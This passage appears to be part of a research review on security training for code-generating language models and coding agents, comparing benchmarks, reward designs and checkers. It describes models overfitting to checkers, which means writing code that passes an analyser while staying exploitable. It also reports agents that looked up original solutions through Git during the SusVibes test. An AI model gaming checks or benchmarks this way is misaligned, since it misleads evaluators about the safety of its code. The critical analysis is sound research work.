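Staying close to the original can also preserve its bugs. In one published example, the task is to add a slash to a piece of text unless the text exceeds a size limit. Both the original and the trained model's program wrongly reject text exactly as long as the limit. Their main difference is how they copy it, shown here in simplified form:

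```c
/* Before security training */
char *out = malloc(strlen(s) + 2);
strcpy(out, s);
strcat(out, "/");

/* After security training */
size_t n = strlen(s);
char *out = malloc(n + 2);
strncpy(out, s, n);
out[n] = '/';
out[n + 1] = '\0';
```

The first version reserves enough memory for the text at its current length. Wu and colleagues point out that the buffer could still overflow if another part of the program lengthened the text between the measurement and the copy. The second version is safer in that situation, but in most programs the two would behave identically. A static analyser that flags every `strcpy` would count the change as a fixed vulnerability.

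### Weaknesses that the prompt does not name

SecCoderX's reward model checks mainly for the one weakness linked to each task. For example, one task asks for a Python function that creates a folder inside a workspace. Its linked weakness is CWE-59, in which an attacker plants a file link that redirects a program to another file. An answer could handle links correctly but accept `../../etc` as a folder name, which leaves it open to path traversal. Fixing that flaw would earn no additional reward if the reward model had already labeled the answer "not vulnerable".

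The reward model is also instructed to consider other vulnerabilities, and its output in a published example covers four weakness types before the verdict. Another flaw could therefore sometimes lower the score. But the reward model gives one verdict for the whole program, and it was trained by comparing that verdict with a label tied to one CWE. The code model therefore gets no separate signal about the other flaws and no consistent reward for avoiding them.

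Wu and colleagues also tested the reward model without naming the weakness to look for. Its average F1 score across four detection datasets fell from 67.9 to 64.0. F1 combines the share of flagged programs that are vulnerable with the share of vulnerable programs that are flagged. The 64.0 average needs checking because it includes identical scores, to two decimal places, for two different datasets, SVEN and R2Vul. Without R2Vul, which had the largest apparent loss, the average drop is 3.2 points instead of 3.9.

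This experiment measures only detection. It did not include training a code model with the less focused reward model, so it is still unknown whether naming one weakness limits what the code model learns about others. A slightly less accurate reward that covers more flaws might transfer better.

A separate ablation removed parts of the reward used to train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. CWEval has 119 tasks, so the percentages can be converted into counts:

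| Training reward | Safe on CyberSecEval | Safe on CWEval |
|---|---|---|
| No security training | 61.5% | 40 of 119 |
| Full reward | 69.4% | 46 of 119 |
| Without the security score | 60.0% | 43 of 119 |
| Without the length score | 63.0% | 40 of 119 |
| Without the structural score | 70.8% | 49 of 119 |
| Without the format score | 69.7% | 49 of 119 |

On CyberSecEval, the security score accounts for the entire gain. On CWEval, training without any reward for security still produced half of the gain, but that half is only three tasks. The full gain of six tasks is about 5 percentage points with one answer per task, and its standard error is about 6 points if the two sets of answers are independent. The CWEval result alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the security reward improved this model.

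### The claim of 10% higher effective safety

Wu and colleagues report that SecCoderX raises effective safety by about 10%, while earlier methods lower it by 14% to 54%, again in relative terms. Averaged over the two benchmarks, SecCoderX raised effective safety by 2.0 points for CodeLlama-7B, 3.5 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 3.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. SafeCoder and PROSEC lowered it by 3 to 15 points. On CWEval alone, SecCoderX lowered CodeLlama's effective safety from 19.0% to 18.1%.

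The scores on individual benchmarks are more informative than their average. Each cell of the next table gives the percentage of answers judged safe on CyberSecEval, followed by the percentage on CWEval.

| Model | No security training | SafeCoder | PROSEC | SecCoderX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 64.5 / 23.5 | 79.1 / 21.0 | 77.0 / 16.0 | 73.6 / 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 62.4 / 32.8 | 70.2 / 18.6 | 71.7 / 14.6 | 68.7 / 42.0 |
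| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.5 / 33.6 | 67.9 / 19.5 | 69.3 / 27.4 | 69.4 / 38.7 |

All three methods look successful on CyberSecEval, where a static analyser grades the answers. On CWEval, SafeCoder and PROSEC made every model worse.

Broken code explains much of this reversal. Effective safety is the average of each answer's functionality score, counting unsafe answers as zero. Dividing it by the share of safe answers therefore gives the average functionality of the safe ones:

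$$
\frac{\text{effective safety}}{\text{share of safe answers}} = \frac{\sum_i f_i s_i}{\sum_i s_i}
$$

where $f_i$ is the functionality of answer $i$ and $s_i$ is 1 if it is safe. Across the models and methods in the table, this average is 74% to 98% on CWEval but only 13% to 54% on CyberSecEval. Code that CWEval calls safe usually works, whereas CyberSecEval gives credit to a lot of code that doesn't. PROSEC raised CodeLlama's share of safe answers on CyberSecEval by 13 points, but the average functionality of those answers fell from 33% to 13%.

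CyberSecEval has no unit tests, so these functionality scores come from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wu and colleagues checked 50 of its judgements by hand and report that most were correct but give no figure. PROSEC also lowered the functionality scores of all three models on CWEval, which uses unit tests.

In tests by Wu and colleagues, PROSEC left CodeLlama's single-attempt score on the exercise set HumanEval+ unchanged at 26% but lowered its functionality score on CWEval from 42% to 27%. The drop seems to contradict the finding by Xu and colleagues that PROSEC does not harm functionality, but they measured functionality on ordinary exercises. A model can therefore keep its general programming ability and still write code that works less often on tasks where security matters.

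These comparisons come from a competing team, and one of them is unfair to PROSEC. No PROSEC-trained version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was available, so Wu and colleagues trained one on data generated for CodeLlama, even though PROSEC is supposed to train each model on its own mistakes. But the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model did even worse on CWEval, and Shi and Zhang independently found that SafeCoder's training reduced the share of working code.

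### PurpCode, SRCode and SecureCodeRL

PurpCode shows the same contrast between benchmarks. Wu and colleagues found that PurpCode-14B wrote safe code on 76.5% of CyberSecEval tasks, compared with 61.4% for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a model of the same size without this security training. On CWEval, PurpCode scored lower than Qwen, at 34.5% compared with 44.9%. PurpCode was not trained from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, so these differences can't be attributed to the security training.

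Wang and colleagues, who developed SecPI, also tested PurpCode on CWEval. They found that 30.9% of PurpCode's answers were both working and secure, and that 64.1% of its working answers were secure, which implies that about 48% of its answers worked. The 30.9% is close to the 31.6% effective safety that Wu and colleagues measured on the same benchmark, though the two measures are not identical.

SecPI's models had higher secure-and-functional rates, from 37.1% to 62.2%. But Wang and colleagues compete with PurpCode's developers, and the compared models differ in their starting points as well as their security training. Even before SecPI, QwQ 32B had a rate of 48.2%, well above PurpCode's. The comparison helps someone choose a model, but measuring what PurpCode's training transferred would require testing PurpCode's base model on the same tasks.

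*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* presents SRCode, a training method that marks some code patterns as good. Tasks in a new benchmark may still call for these patterns, so showing that the model had learned more than the patterns would require separate results for tasks that call for them and tasks that don't.

SecureCodeRL's pilot evaluation provides no evidence about transfer, because so little of the code worked. Bandit reported no flaws, so splitting the results by weakness type or language would give only zeros, which could mean that the code was secure, that it was broken, or that it had flaws Bandit doesn't recognise.

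## Repository-level tasks and coding agents

The prompt for a short exercise usually contains everything a model needs. But much professional programming involves changing an existing project, and developers often give this work to a coding agent, a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands over many steps. A model that has learned to write secure functions can still make insecure changes to a project, because whether a change is secure may depend on code the model hasn't read.

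### When the safeguard is in another file

OpenEMR, an open-source system for medical records, has a page for amending a patient's record. An older version let any logged-in user do this, a vulnerability with the public identifier CVE-2022-2732. Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *A.S.E 2.0*, turned it into a coding task. They deleted the vulnerable part of the page and asked models to rewrite it from a description that didn't mention security. These are the relevant lines, slightly simplified:

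```php
// demographics.php, another page: the project's rule for amendments
'auth' => AclMain::aclCheckCore('patients', 'amendment', '', 'write'),

// add_edit_amendments.php: the check that the model needs to write
if (!AclMain::aclCheckCore('patients', 'amendment')) { exit; }

// add_edit_amendments.php, further down: a check for something else
$haveAccess = AclMain::aclCheckCore('patients', 'trans');
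```

Only the code in `demographics.php` shows that a user needs the `amendment` permission. The page the model is editing checks a different permission, `trans`, and only to decide how to display the form. Two similar pages have no check.

Six models each made three attempts per prompt. When the prompt included only the page, none of the 18 attempts was secure. When it added general security advice, one was. Failed attempts typically either checked only that the user had logged in or required administrator rights, which locked out clinicians who should have had access. When the prompt included the relevant code from other files, 12 attempts were secure, and another four checked the permission too late, after processing the request. This is an extreme case, because the researchers picked the access-control task on which results varied most with the prompt.

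The flaw can also span several files. In some of the researchers' tasks, the original fix also changed other files, which stayed vulnerable during the test. In 14% of the working but exploitable answers to these tasks, the model protected the code it wrote but relied on an unchecked value from elsewhere in the project.

The code an agent reads can make the code it writes more or less secure. The full benchmark has 145 tasks from 51 projects and uses exploit tests to check the answers. When the researchers removed one kind of safeguard from the code they showed the models, the secure-and-functional rate fell by 4 to 8 percentage points. When they kept the safeguard but added one insecure example from the same project, the share of working but exploitable code rose by 6 percentage points.

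They then let agents explore the projects freely, using Claude Code and two versions of SWE-agent, an open-source agent program. The agents saw the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs. About 71% of their searches were for functional terms, such as the name of a file format, and 9% were for security terms. The agents wrote working code 3 to 7 percentage points more often than the best automatic method of selecting code for the same model, but their secure-and-functional rate was within 1.3 points of that method's.

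When an agent saw the safeguard and used it, 34.5% of runs produced working and secure code, compared with 12.7% when it never saw the safeguard. This doesn't prove that seeing the safeguard caused the difference, since safeguards may be easier to find in easier tasks. Even when agents saw the safeguard, they didn't use it in 41% of runs, and only 15.8% of those runs succeeded. Security training on single functions might improve how a model uses a safeguard it has seen, but it gives the model no practice in finding one.

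### Agents without security training

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 requests to add a feature to a Python project. "Vibe coding" means describing the software you want to an agent and accepting its code with little review. For each request, the researchers took a project as it was before programmers fixed a real vulnerability, removed the whole feature containing the vulnerability and asked agents to write the feature again. The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and a solution averages 175 lines. One set of tests checks whether the feature works, and another checks whether the new code has the original vulnerability.

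SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%. Across all 12 combinations of agent program and model, the second figure ranged from 3.8% to 12.9%. In one example, an agent rewrote the password-checking function in Django, a popular web framework. Its version returned immediately if an account had no usable password, whereas the secure version does a dummy calculation so that every login attempt takes about the same time. An attacker could use the timing difference to find out which usernames exist.

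Telling the agent which weakness to avoid raised the share of its code that was both secure and functional only from 11.8% to 15.1%, and slightly lowered the share that was functional. Naming weaknesses helped much more in the BRACE experiments on short tasks, although the measures aren't directly comparable. An agent that knows a task involves access control still has to find out which permission to check and where the project defines it.

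In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on memory-safety flaws in C and C++. They identified the change that introduced each vulnerability and confirmed it by running an exploit on the versions before and after. Agents started from the earlier version, with a description of the change the programmer had intended. The 105 tasks come from 41 projects averaging 555,000 lines of code. The best agent, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote working and secure code for 23.8% of the tasks. A solution didn't count as secure if the static analyser Semgrep reported a new problem, so this figure may exclude some safe code.

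In *RealSec-bench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested language models that could not explore the project themselves. Their benchmark has 105 tasks from 30 Java projects, and more than half concern log injection, in which an attacker writes false entries into a program's log. They checked security with CodeQL and used a panel of language models to review its warnings and remove false alarms. All five models produced code that was both secure and functional on fewer than 6% of the tasks, mainly because most of the code didn't work. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed the functional tests on only 16% of the tasks.

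RealSec-bench also records how many steps between functions data takes from its source to the dangerous operation, from none to 34. GPT-4.1 reached 5.7% on tasks with no such step, and the best result on tasks with two steps was 1.9%. But these percentages match 6 and 2 out of all 105 tasks, so they may be shares of the whole benchmark instead of rates within each group. They therefore can't establish whether flaws are harder to avoid when data takes more steps between functions.

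### From short Python tasks to server applications

SecPI comes closest to testing whether security training on short tasks helps with larger ones. Wang and colleagues trained their models on short Python problems and also tested them on BaxBench's server applications, which use 14 frameworks. QwQ 32B's secure-and-functional rate rose from 18.4% to 22.0% on BaxBench (the abstract gives the starting rate as 18.2%) and from 48.2% to 62.2% on the short tasks in CWEval.

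To prepare the models for BaxBench's format, the researchers had GPT-4o convert suitable problems from their training set into 484 server specifications, which they combined with the 14 frameworks to make 6,776 tasks. A reasoning model attempted each task twice, and the researchers trained their models on the answers that passed the functional tests before applying SecPI. The test therefore shows that security training on short problems can improve larger programs once a model has practised writing them, but not what SecPI would do for a model that had never seen the format.

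There was less room for improvement on BaxBench, where the gain was 3.6 points, than on CWEval, where it was 14.0. If security training doesn't help a model write working code more often, it can raise the secure-and-functional rate only by making working but insecure answers secure. Before training, about 29% of QwQ's BaxBench answers worked and 18.4% were also secure, which left 10.5% that worked but were insecure. On CWEval, 35.6% worked but were insecure. The table compares each model's gain with this room for improvement, calculated from the published rates.

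| Model | CWEval gain | CWEval room | BaxBench gain | BaxBench room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 14.0 | 35.6 | 3.6 | 10.5 |
| Qwen 32B-D | 7.2 | 27.1 | 1.6 | 8.5 |
| Qwen 14B-D | 7.5 | 25.5 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| Llama 70B-D | 8.4 | 26.2 | 2.0 | 7.3 |

On average, training achieved 32% of the possible improvement on CWEval and 29% on BaxBench. By this measure, it worked about as well on BaxBench's server applications as on CWEval's short tasks. But the gains on BaxBench are small, and its 392 tasks come from only 28 scenarios, so the similarity could be partly chance. BaxBench also tests different weaknesses from CWEval, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of task size.

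On BaxBench, SecPI raised the secure share of working code much more than the secure-and-functional rate because few answers worked before training, and that number fell afterwards. The share of working answers dropped for all four models, including from about 29% to 26% for QwQ 32B and from 15% to 12% for Llama 70B-D. Adding SecPI's structured security prompt to Llama without SecPI training gave a secure-and-functional rate of 10.2%, about the same as the 10.1% after training.

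### How SecureVibe trains an agent

In *SecureVibe* (September 2026), Wang, Peng and colleagues apply security training to the agent's whole process of reading, editing and testing. They first compared the records of two agents on SusVibes, one using GPT 5.6 Sol and the other the smaller Qwen 3.5 35B, looking for security planning, coding and testing.

GPT 5.6 Sol did all three more often. Its working solutions were more likely to be secure when this work addressed the weakness in the task, with correlations of 0.29 for planning, 0.47 for coding and 0.20 for testing. Security tests overall, including those for other weaknesses, had a correlation of −0.19 with secure solutions. This doesn't mean that testing does harm, since difficult tasks might prompt more of it. But it suggests that training an agent only to do more security work may not be enough.

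The researchers therefore trained Qwen 3.5 35B on four kinds of task. They had a larger model, MiniMax M2.7, attempt each task many times and kept only the successful attempts.

| Training task | What the agent receives | What counts as success | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality-focused coding | A request for a feature and a general security reminder | Code that passes the functional and security tests | 505 |
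| Security-focused coding | The same request and details of the weakness to avoid | Code that passes the functional and security tests | 938 |
| Security planning | The request and a list of possible weaknesses | Identifying the correct weakness | 95 |
| Security testing | The request and the actual weakness | A test that tells a vulnerable version from a secure one | 110 |

In the supervised stage, Qwen learned to imitate these successful attempts. Practice in planning matters because users seldom know the security risks of the features they ask for. Practice in testing matters too, since the agent has no access to the benchmark's security tests and has to write its own.

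The researchers then continued training in two different ways. One was reinforcement learning with GRPO. The agent attempted each task several times, and each attempt that produced a usable change to the project received the reward

$$
R = \begin{cases}
1 & \text{if it works and is secure}\\
0.5 & \text{if it works but is insecure}\\
-0.5 & \text{if it does not work}
\end{cases}
$$

A change that couldn't be applied received −0.75, and an attempt with no valid submission received −1. The partial reward for working code gives the agent something to learn from when no attempt is secure, but it can reinforce insecure code. Suppose two of four attempts work but are insecure and the other two fail. The rewards are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so GRPO gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and training makes the insecure solutions more likely. The reward can favour a secure solution over an insecure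 one only if the agent sometimes finds a secure one. About 30% of attempts earned the full reward on AutoBaxBench, one of the two training datasets, but only 15% did on PatchEval-Gen, the other.

The hint-guided variant gives the agent more to learn from when it seldom succeeds. The same model acts as both student and teacher. The student sees the ordinary request $x$, while the teacher sees $\tilde{x}$, which also contains hints about the weakness. The student writes a solution $\hat{y}$, and training brings its probabilities for each next token closer to the teacher's:

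$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_t D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde{x}, \hat{y}_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})\big)\right]
$$

$D$ measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities, and training updates only the student's side. For a path traversal task, a hint might be that the program must work out a file's real location and check that it is inside the permitted folder. The student gradually learns to write as if it had seen the hint.

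GPT 5.6 Sol wrote hints at four levels of detail. Hints that only pointed to the type of weakness barely improved security, as in SusVibes. The researchers used the most detailed level, which included specific attack inputs and the correct response to them. GPT 5.6 Sol saw the security tests when it wrote these hints, so the training may steer the model toward what those tests check. According to the appendix, this variant kept the reinforcement learning reward and added the teacher's guidance to it, so comparing the two variants doesn't show what hints would achieve on their own.

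### Which of SecureVibe's tests are new

SecureVibe uses four benchmarks, which form two similar pairs:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks | Role in SecureVibe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchEval-Gen | Add a feature to an existing project | 200 | Training and validation |
| SusVibes | Add a feature to an existing project | 186 | Test only |
| AutoBaxBench | Build a web application from scratch | 560 | Training and validation |
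| BaxBench | Build a web application from scratch | 392 | Test only |

PatchEval-Gen was built with the same procedure as SusVibes but excludes any vulnerability that also appears in SusVibes. AutoBaxBench follows BaxBench's design and uses the same six languages, but the two share no scenarios. SusVibes and BaxBench therefore test new tasks of the same kind as those used in training. Neither measures transfer from short functions to whole projects, because the training already used whole projects.

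The validation results from Wang, Peng and colleagues are weaker evidence than they look, because the models from the later training stages appear to have trained on the validation tasks. The supervised stage used 100 PatchEval-Gen and 140 AutoBaxBench tasks, and the later stages used the remaining 100 and 420. The "held-out validation set" also has 100 and 420 tasks. If the published numbers are correct, these must be the same tasks the later stages used, since neither dataset has any others left. The supervised model had not trained on them.

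### Results after each stage

The next table gives the share of working solutions on the validation tasks, followed by the secure-and-functional rate, both in per cent. For comparison, it includes two simpler versions of the supervised stage. One used only secure coding examples, and the other mixed functional and security coding examples without separate planning or testing tasks.

| Training | PatchEval-Gen | AutoBaxBench |
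|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 / 13.3 | 33.7 / 18.5 |
| Supervised, secure coding only | 62.0 / 9.3 | 48.1 / 27.9 |
| Supervised, simple mixture | 54.7 / 10.0 | 43.4 / 24.1 |
| Supervised, all four kinds of task | 62.0 / 12.7 | 47.7 / 32.2 |
| Four kinds of task, then reinforcement learning | 60.7 / 14.0 | 51.0 / 33.9 |
| Four kinds of task, then hint-guided training | 60.0 / 15.3 | 46.8 / 32.9 |

On AutoBaxBench, the supervised stage produced 13.7 of the 15.4 points that the model had gained by the end of reinforcement learning. Much of this came from writing more working code, which would have added 7.7 points even if the share of working code that was secure had stayed at its original 55%. That share rose to 68%, so the model also became better at security.

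Security hardly improved on PatchEval-Gen. The supervised stage slightly lowered the secure-and-functional rate, and the best final result was only two points, or two tasks, above the starting rate. The later stages apparently used these same tasks for training, which makes the small gain more disappointing.

Planning and testing tasks seem to help. The model trained on all four kinds of task scored 8 points higher on AutoBaxBench and 3 points higher on PatchEval-Gen than the model trained on the simple mixture, with almost the same number of examples. Both models had learned from successful secure solutions, so the presence of security examples probably doesn't explain the difference.

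On BaxBench, the share of working solutions rose from 32.9% to 36.5% after the supervised stage, then to 41.1% with reinforcement learning or 38.3% with hint-guided training. Reinforcement learning also gave the largest gain in the secure-and-functional rate, 6.9 points. On SusVibes, the share of working solutions rose by up to 13.6 points, and hint-guided training gave the best security results. Averaged over both benchmarks, hint-guided training raised the secure-and-functional rate by 4.8 points. During the SusVibes test, the researchers blocked agents from retrieving code online through Git because the agents had often looked up the original solutions.

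Some of these gains reflect better general programming skill. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems not focused on security, the supervised model's score rose from 60.9% to 65.0%, and the other two versions scored 63.4% and 64.7%. A comparison model trained on successful solutions to ordinary project tasks, without security content, would have helped separate general programming skill from security skill.

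The researchers also point out that SecureVibe has a smaller gap between working solutions and secure ones on SusVibes than GPT 5.6 Sol does. A model that writes less working code can have a smaller gap without being better at security, because the gap can't exceed the share of solutions that work. Their analysis includes 166 working SusVibes solutions from GPT 5.6 Sol. If the model attempted each task once, it solved 89% of them, far more than the older models in the original SusVibes study.

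### Weakness types absent from SecureVibe's training

The strongest evidence of transfer comes from tasks with weakness types that occur in neither training dataset. There are 78 such tasks in SusVibes and 140 in BaxBench. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of solutions:

| Training | SusVibes: working | SusVibes: working and secure | BaxBench: working | BaxBench: working and secure |
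|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 6 | 44 | 15 |
| Supervised stage | 24 | 10 | 47 | 19 |
| Reinforcement learning | 26 | 12 | 55 | 25 |
| Hint-guided training | 30 | 15 | 56 | 19 |

On SusVibes, hint-guided training raised the number of working and secure solutions from 6 to 15 (paired test, p = 0.012). Of the 78 tasks, 71 involve only weakness types not seen in training. But the total number of working solutions also nearly doubled, to 30. If the share of working solutions that were secure had stayed the same, about 11 of those 30 would have been secure, so more than half of the gain could have come from writing more working code.

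The split between seen and unseen weakness types is also only by CWE number. In the paper's breakdown by theme, every theme in SusVibes except resource exhaustion also occurs in the training data, so many unseen types may closely resemble types in that data.

BaxBench seems to offer a cleaner test. Of its 392 tasks, 140 involve weakness types unseen in training: log injection, unrestricted file upload and resource exhaustion, in which an attacker makes a program use up its memory or processing time. Resource exhaustion appears to account for 112 of the 140, and the training data has nothing on that theme. Reinforcement learning raised the secure-and-functional rate by 7.1 points on the 140 tasks and by 6.9 points across all 392, which implies a gain of about 6.8 points on the others. The transfer ratio would then be about 1.

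However, the same breakdown lists every BaxBench task under error and exception handling, a theme that also covers all of AutoBaxBench. If an answer must pass the security tests for every weakness in its task, a model could score better on the "unseen" tasks just by handling errors more safely, which it had been trained to do. The researchers found that exception handling was one of the areas where reinforcement learning helped most. Separate results for resource exhaustion would be much more informative than the combined score.

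Hint-guided training produced as much working code on these BaxBench tasks as reinforcement learning did, but the amount of secure code was no higher than after the supervised stage alone. Of the working code, 34% was secure, the same share as before any training. The method's strong result on SusVibes therefore doesn't extend to every kind of project task.

### Repeating a weakness just fixed

An agent might also learn about security from its own mistakes as it works. In *PRECEPT*, Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) tested this with Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, all running on the same model, Qwen3.6. Each agent wrote a program that worked but had a vulnerability, saw which security tests had failed and tried to fix the vulnerability. It later received another task with the same weakness type. The tasks were Python problems from the SeCodePLT benchmark, so the study tested agents but not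 their work on large projects.

The agents fixed the vulnerability 85.7% of the time. In a new session, they then introduced the same weakness in 26.7% of runs, almost the same rate as agents that had never seen the earlier failure (27.5%).

Having the earlier fix still in the conversation helped the agents only on variants of the same problem. When the task straight after the fix was a variant, they repeated the weakness in 13.9% of runs, compared with 36.7% without an earlier fix. When it was a different problem with the same weakness type, the fix didn't help: the rate was 20.0% with it and 18.3% without. This resembles the pattern explanation for trained models, because the agents reused a particular repair but didn't apply the idea behind it elsewhere.

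PRECEPT, the researchers' own method, gives the agent a written library of security principles and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The library starts from published guidance and changes in response to the agent's failures. A revised principle describes the class of code it applies to, what the code must ensure and what it must still allow. The system keeps a revision only if new runs show that it improves security without breaking too much working code. With this library, the agents repeated the weakness in 11.5% of runs, compared with 15.0% when they carried forward notes they had written themselves.

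More specific advice helped even without the full method. When the researchers selected the published principles relevant to each weakness, recurrence was 23.3%, a change small enough to be chance. Restating the relevant principle for the class of code in the task reduced recurrence to 16.7%. Guo, Patir and colleagues held out whole groups of similar problems when developing the library. They split the tasks by problem, not weakness type, so the results show that the principles carry over to new problems but not that they help with weaknesses the library has never covered.

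## Overfitting to the weakness list and to the checker

Security training can raise a model's score without making its code safer in general. The model may overfit to the weakness list, improving only on the weaknesses that the training covered. It may also overfit to the checker, learning to write code that the checker accepts whether or not that code is harder to attack.

Suppose a model learns to keep every file it opens inside the permitted folder but still builds database queries by joining strings. It has overfitted to the weakness list, although its file handling really is safer. Now suppose that the training checker accepts any program that removes `../` from file names:

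```python
# Accepted by this checker, but insecure
name = name.replace("../", "")
return open("/srv/files/" + name)

# Checks the location that the program will actually open
path = os.path.realpath("/srv/files/" + name)
if not path.startswith("/srv/files/"):
    raise ValueError("outside the permitted folder")
return open(path)
```

If code removes `../` from a visitor's input in a single pass, the visitor can enter `....//`, which becomes `../` and still lets them reach files outside the folder. A model that learns to write this insecure code has overfitted to the checker and is no safer, even on the weakness it was trained on.

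Different tests reveal the two failures:

| Test | General improvement | Overfitting to the weakness list | Overfitting to the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weaknesses, training checker | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Trained weaknesses, new checker | Gain | Gain | Little or none |
| Held-out weaknesses, training checker | Gain | Little or none | Possible gain |
| Held-out weaknesses, new checker | Gain | Little or none | Little or none |

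Few studies run more than one or two of these tests. Localized preference optimisation did well on held-out weaknesses, but it was evaluated with the same analysers used in creating its training data. SecCoderX's benchmarks used new checkers but did not separate weaknesses covered in training from new ones.

Overfitting to the weakness list and overfitting to the checker can also have the same cause, because a checker's rules are themselves a list of weaknesses. REAL's analyser covers 18 types of weakness, and SecCoderX's reward model checks mainly for the one weakness linked to each task. With either reward, a model can leave other flaws in its code with little or no penalty.

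### How often analysers and exploits disagree

In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu and colleagues tested 28,984 answers that six general-purpose models had written for tasks in real projects. All of the answers had passed the functional tests. The researchers checked each one with two static analysers, CodeQL and Joern, using queries for the weakness in that task, and then attacked it with an exploit for the original vulnerability.

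The analysers and the exploits disagreed on 36.8% of the answers. When the analysers flagged an answer, the exploit succeeded 87% of the time (a precision of 0.87). But the analysers flagged only 60% of the answers that the exploit broke (a recall of 0.60). Among the flaws they missed were bounds checks that were wrong by one. Scaled to 1,000 working answers, the published counts are:

| | Exploit succeeds | Exploit fails |
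|---|---|---|
| Analysers flag the answer | 454 | 66 |
| Analysers find nothing | 303 | 177 |

Yu and colleagues did not train a model, but their results can be used to estimate how these errors could affect training. About 76 in every 100 working answers were exploitable, and the analysers flagged 45 of those 76. If training removed every flaw that the analysers flagged and changed nothing else, the analysers would find no flaws, but about 30 in 100 answers would still be exploitable.

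That is the favourable case, because it assumes that the model fixes what the analysers flag. The share of code that passes the analysers would rise by 52 percentage points, from 48% to 100%, and the share that resists the exploit would rise by 45 points. If the model instead learned to rewrite the same flaws in a form that the analysers don't recognise, the first share would still rise by 52 points but the second wouldn't rise at all, so the analysers' score can't distinguish between the two cases.

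The exploit verdicts are also sometimes wrong. For 40 tasks, Yu and colleagues wrote three variants of each exploit, such as the same attack in a different encoding. The variants broke 7.3% of the answers that had resisted the original. So some of the 66 answers that the analysers flagged but the exploit didn't break may be vulnerable.

The choice of checker also changed which approach looked best. Yu and colleagues ranked 13 ways of selecting project code to show a model, once by the analysers' results and once by the exploits. The two rankings correlated at only 0.56, where 1 means an identical order. They conclude that relying on analysers alone would have favoured methods whose code merely contains defensive patterns.

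*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found much closer agreement between a static analyser and exploit tests. The researchers trained models to review code, not to write it, by having attacker models hide known kinds of weakness in changes to real applications for the reviewer models to find. In a sample of 600 changes, the analyser flagged 425, but the tests could not exploit 35 of these. The tests could exploit 409 changes in total, and the analyser missed 19 of them. The two methods therefore disagreed on 9% of the changes, a quarter of the rate in *A.S.E 2.0*.

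Weaknesses were easier for the analyser to detect in this study because they came from a fixed set of types, and the researchers used the same list of dangerous function calls to find many of the places to plant them and to run the static check. In *A.S.E 2.0*, models made their own mistakes in seven programming languages, and the analysers missed 40% of the exploitable code that models wrote, compared with 17% of the original vulnerable versions. Because an analyser's accuracy depends on the code it examines, security training can affect that accuracy by changing the code models write.

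### Six rewards for the same training tasks

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* provides the best evidence of what happens when a model trains against such checkers. Its method, FALCON, separates the search for an attack from the judgement of whether the attack worked. A language model writes probes, which are short scripts that call the program with hostile input but don't specify the correct result. The system runs each probe and records the results, including output, errors and side effects such as attempts to run commands.

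Fixed rules then check the record for crashes and 21 signs of a successful attack. For path traversal, a probe plants a file with a unique marker outside the permitted folder, and the rule checks whether the program reads or returns it. The attacking model can produce false evidence, for example by writing a probe that itself opens the planted file. FALCON discards such probes, which made up 11% of 24,515 probes in one set of tests.

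For training, the researchers used the dataset of 655 training tasks and 164 held-out tasks that Yao and colleagues had used for REAL. The reward was the same in every setting except for its security term:

$$
r = \tfrac{1}{2}\,r_{\text{func}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,r_{\text{sec}}
$$

Here $r_{\text{func}}$ is the share of functional tests passed and $r_{\text{sec}}$ is the checker's score. Three settings each used one checker, either REAL's static analyser, SecCodePRM (a language model trained to score the security of code) or FALCON. The other three averaged the scores of two checkers. The held-out tasks were graded with the dataset's own functional and security tests, which were not used in any reward.

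In FALCON, $r_{\text{sec}}$ is 0 if a probe exposes a violation and 1 otherwise, even when no probe produces usable evidence. The researchers chose this to avoid penalising correct code. As a result, a working program with an exposed violation gets the same total, 0.5, as a program that fails every functional test but shows no violation.

The table gives the secure-and-functional rate on the held-out tasks, from three training runs per setting. Its labels for the two combinations with FALCON are correct only if the paper reports their results in the order it lists them.

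| Source of the security reward | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|
| REAL's analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL's analyser and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL's analyser | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

All six training rewards rose steadily, but the held-out scores differ by more than 20 points within each model. When the smaller model was trained with only REAL's analyser or only SecCodePRM, its score fell late in training, as one would expect if it was learning to satisfy the checker.

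Ordinary memorisation could have contributed to the fall. The models trained on the 655 tasks 50 times, and the held-out score also drops if their code doesn't work on new tasks. But all six settings used the same number of passes over the tasks and the same functional reward, so memorisation alone doesn't explain why the choice of checker mattered so much. Separate figures for functionality and security would show how much of the difference came from each.

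With 164 held-out tasks, a difference between two settings has a standard error of about 5 points if the answers are independent. The comparison should be somewhat more precise than that because every setting uses the same tasks. FALCON's lead of 10 to 20 points over the other two checkers is fairly convincing, but the order of the two combinations with FALCON is uncertain because it reverses between the two model sizes.

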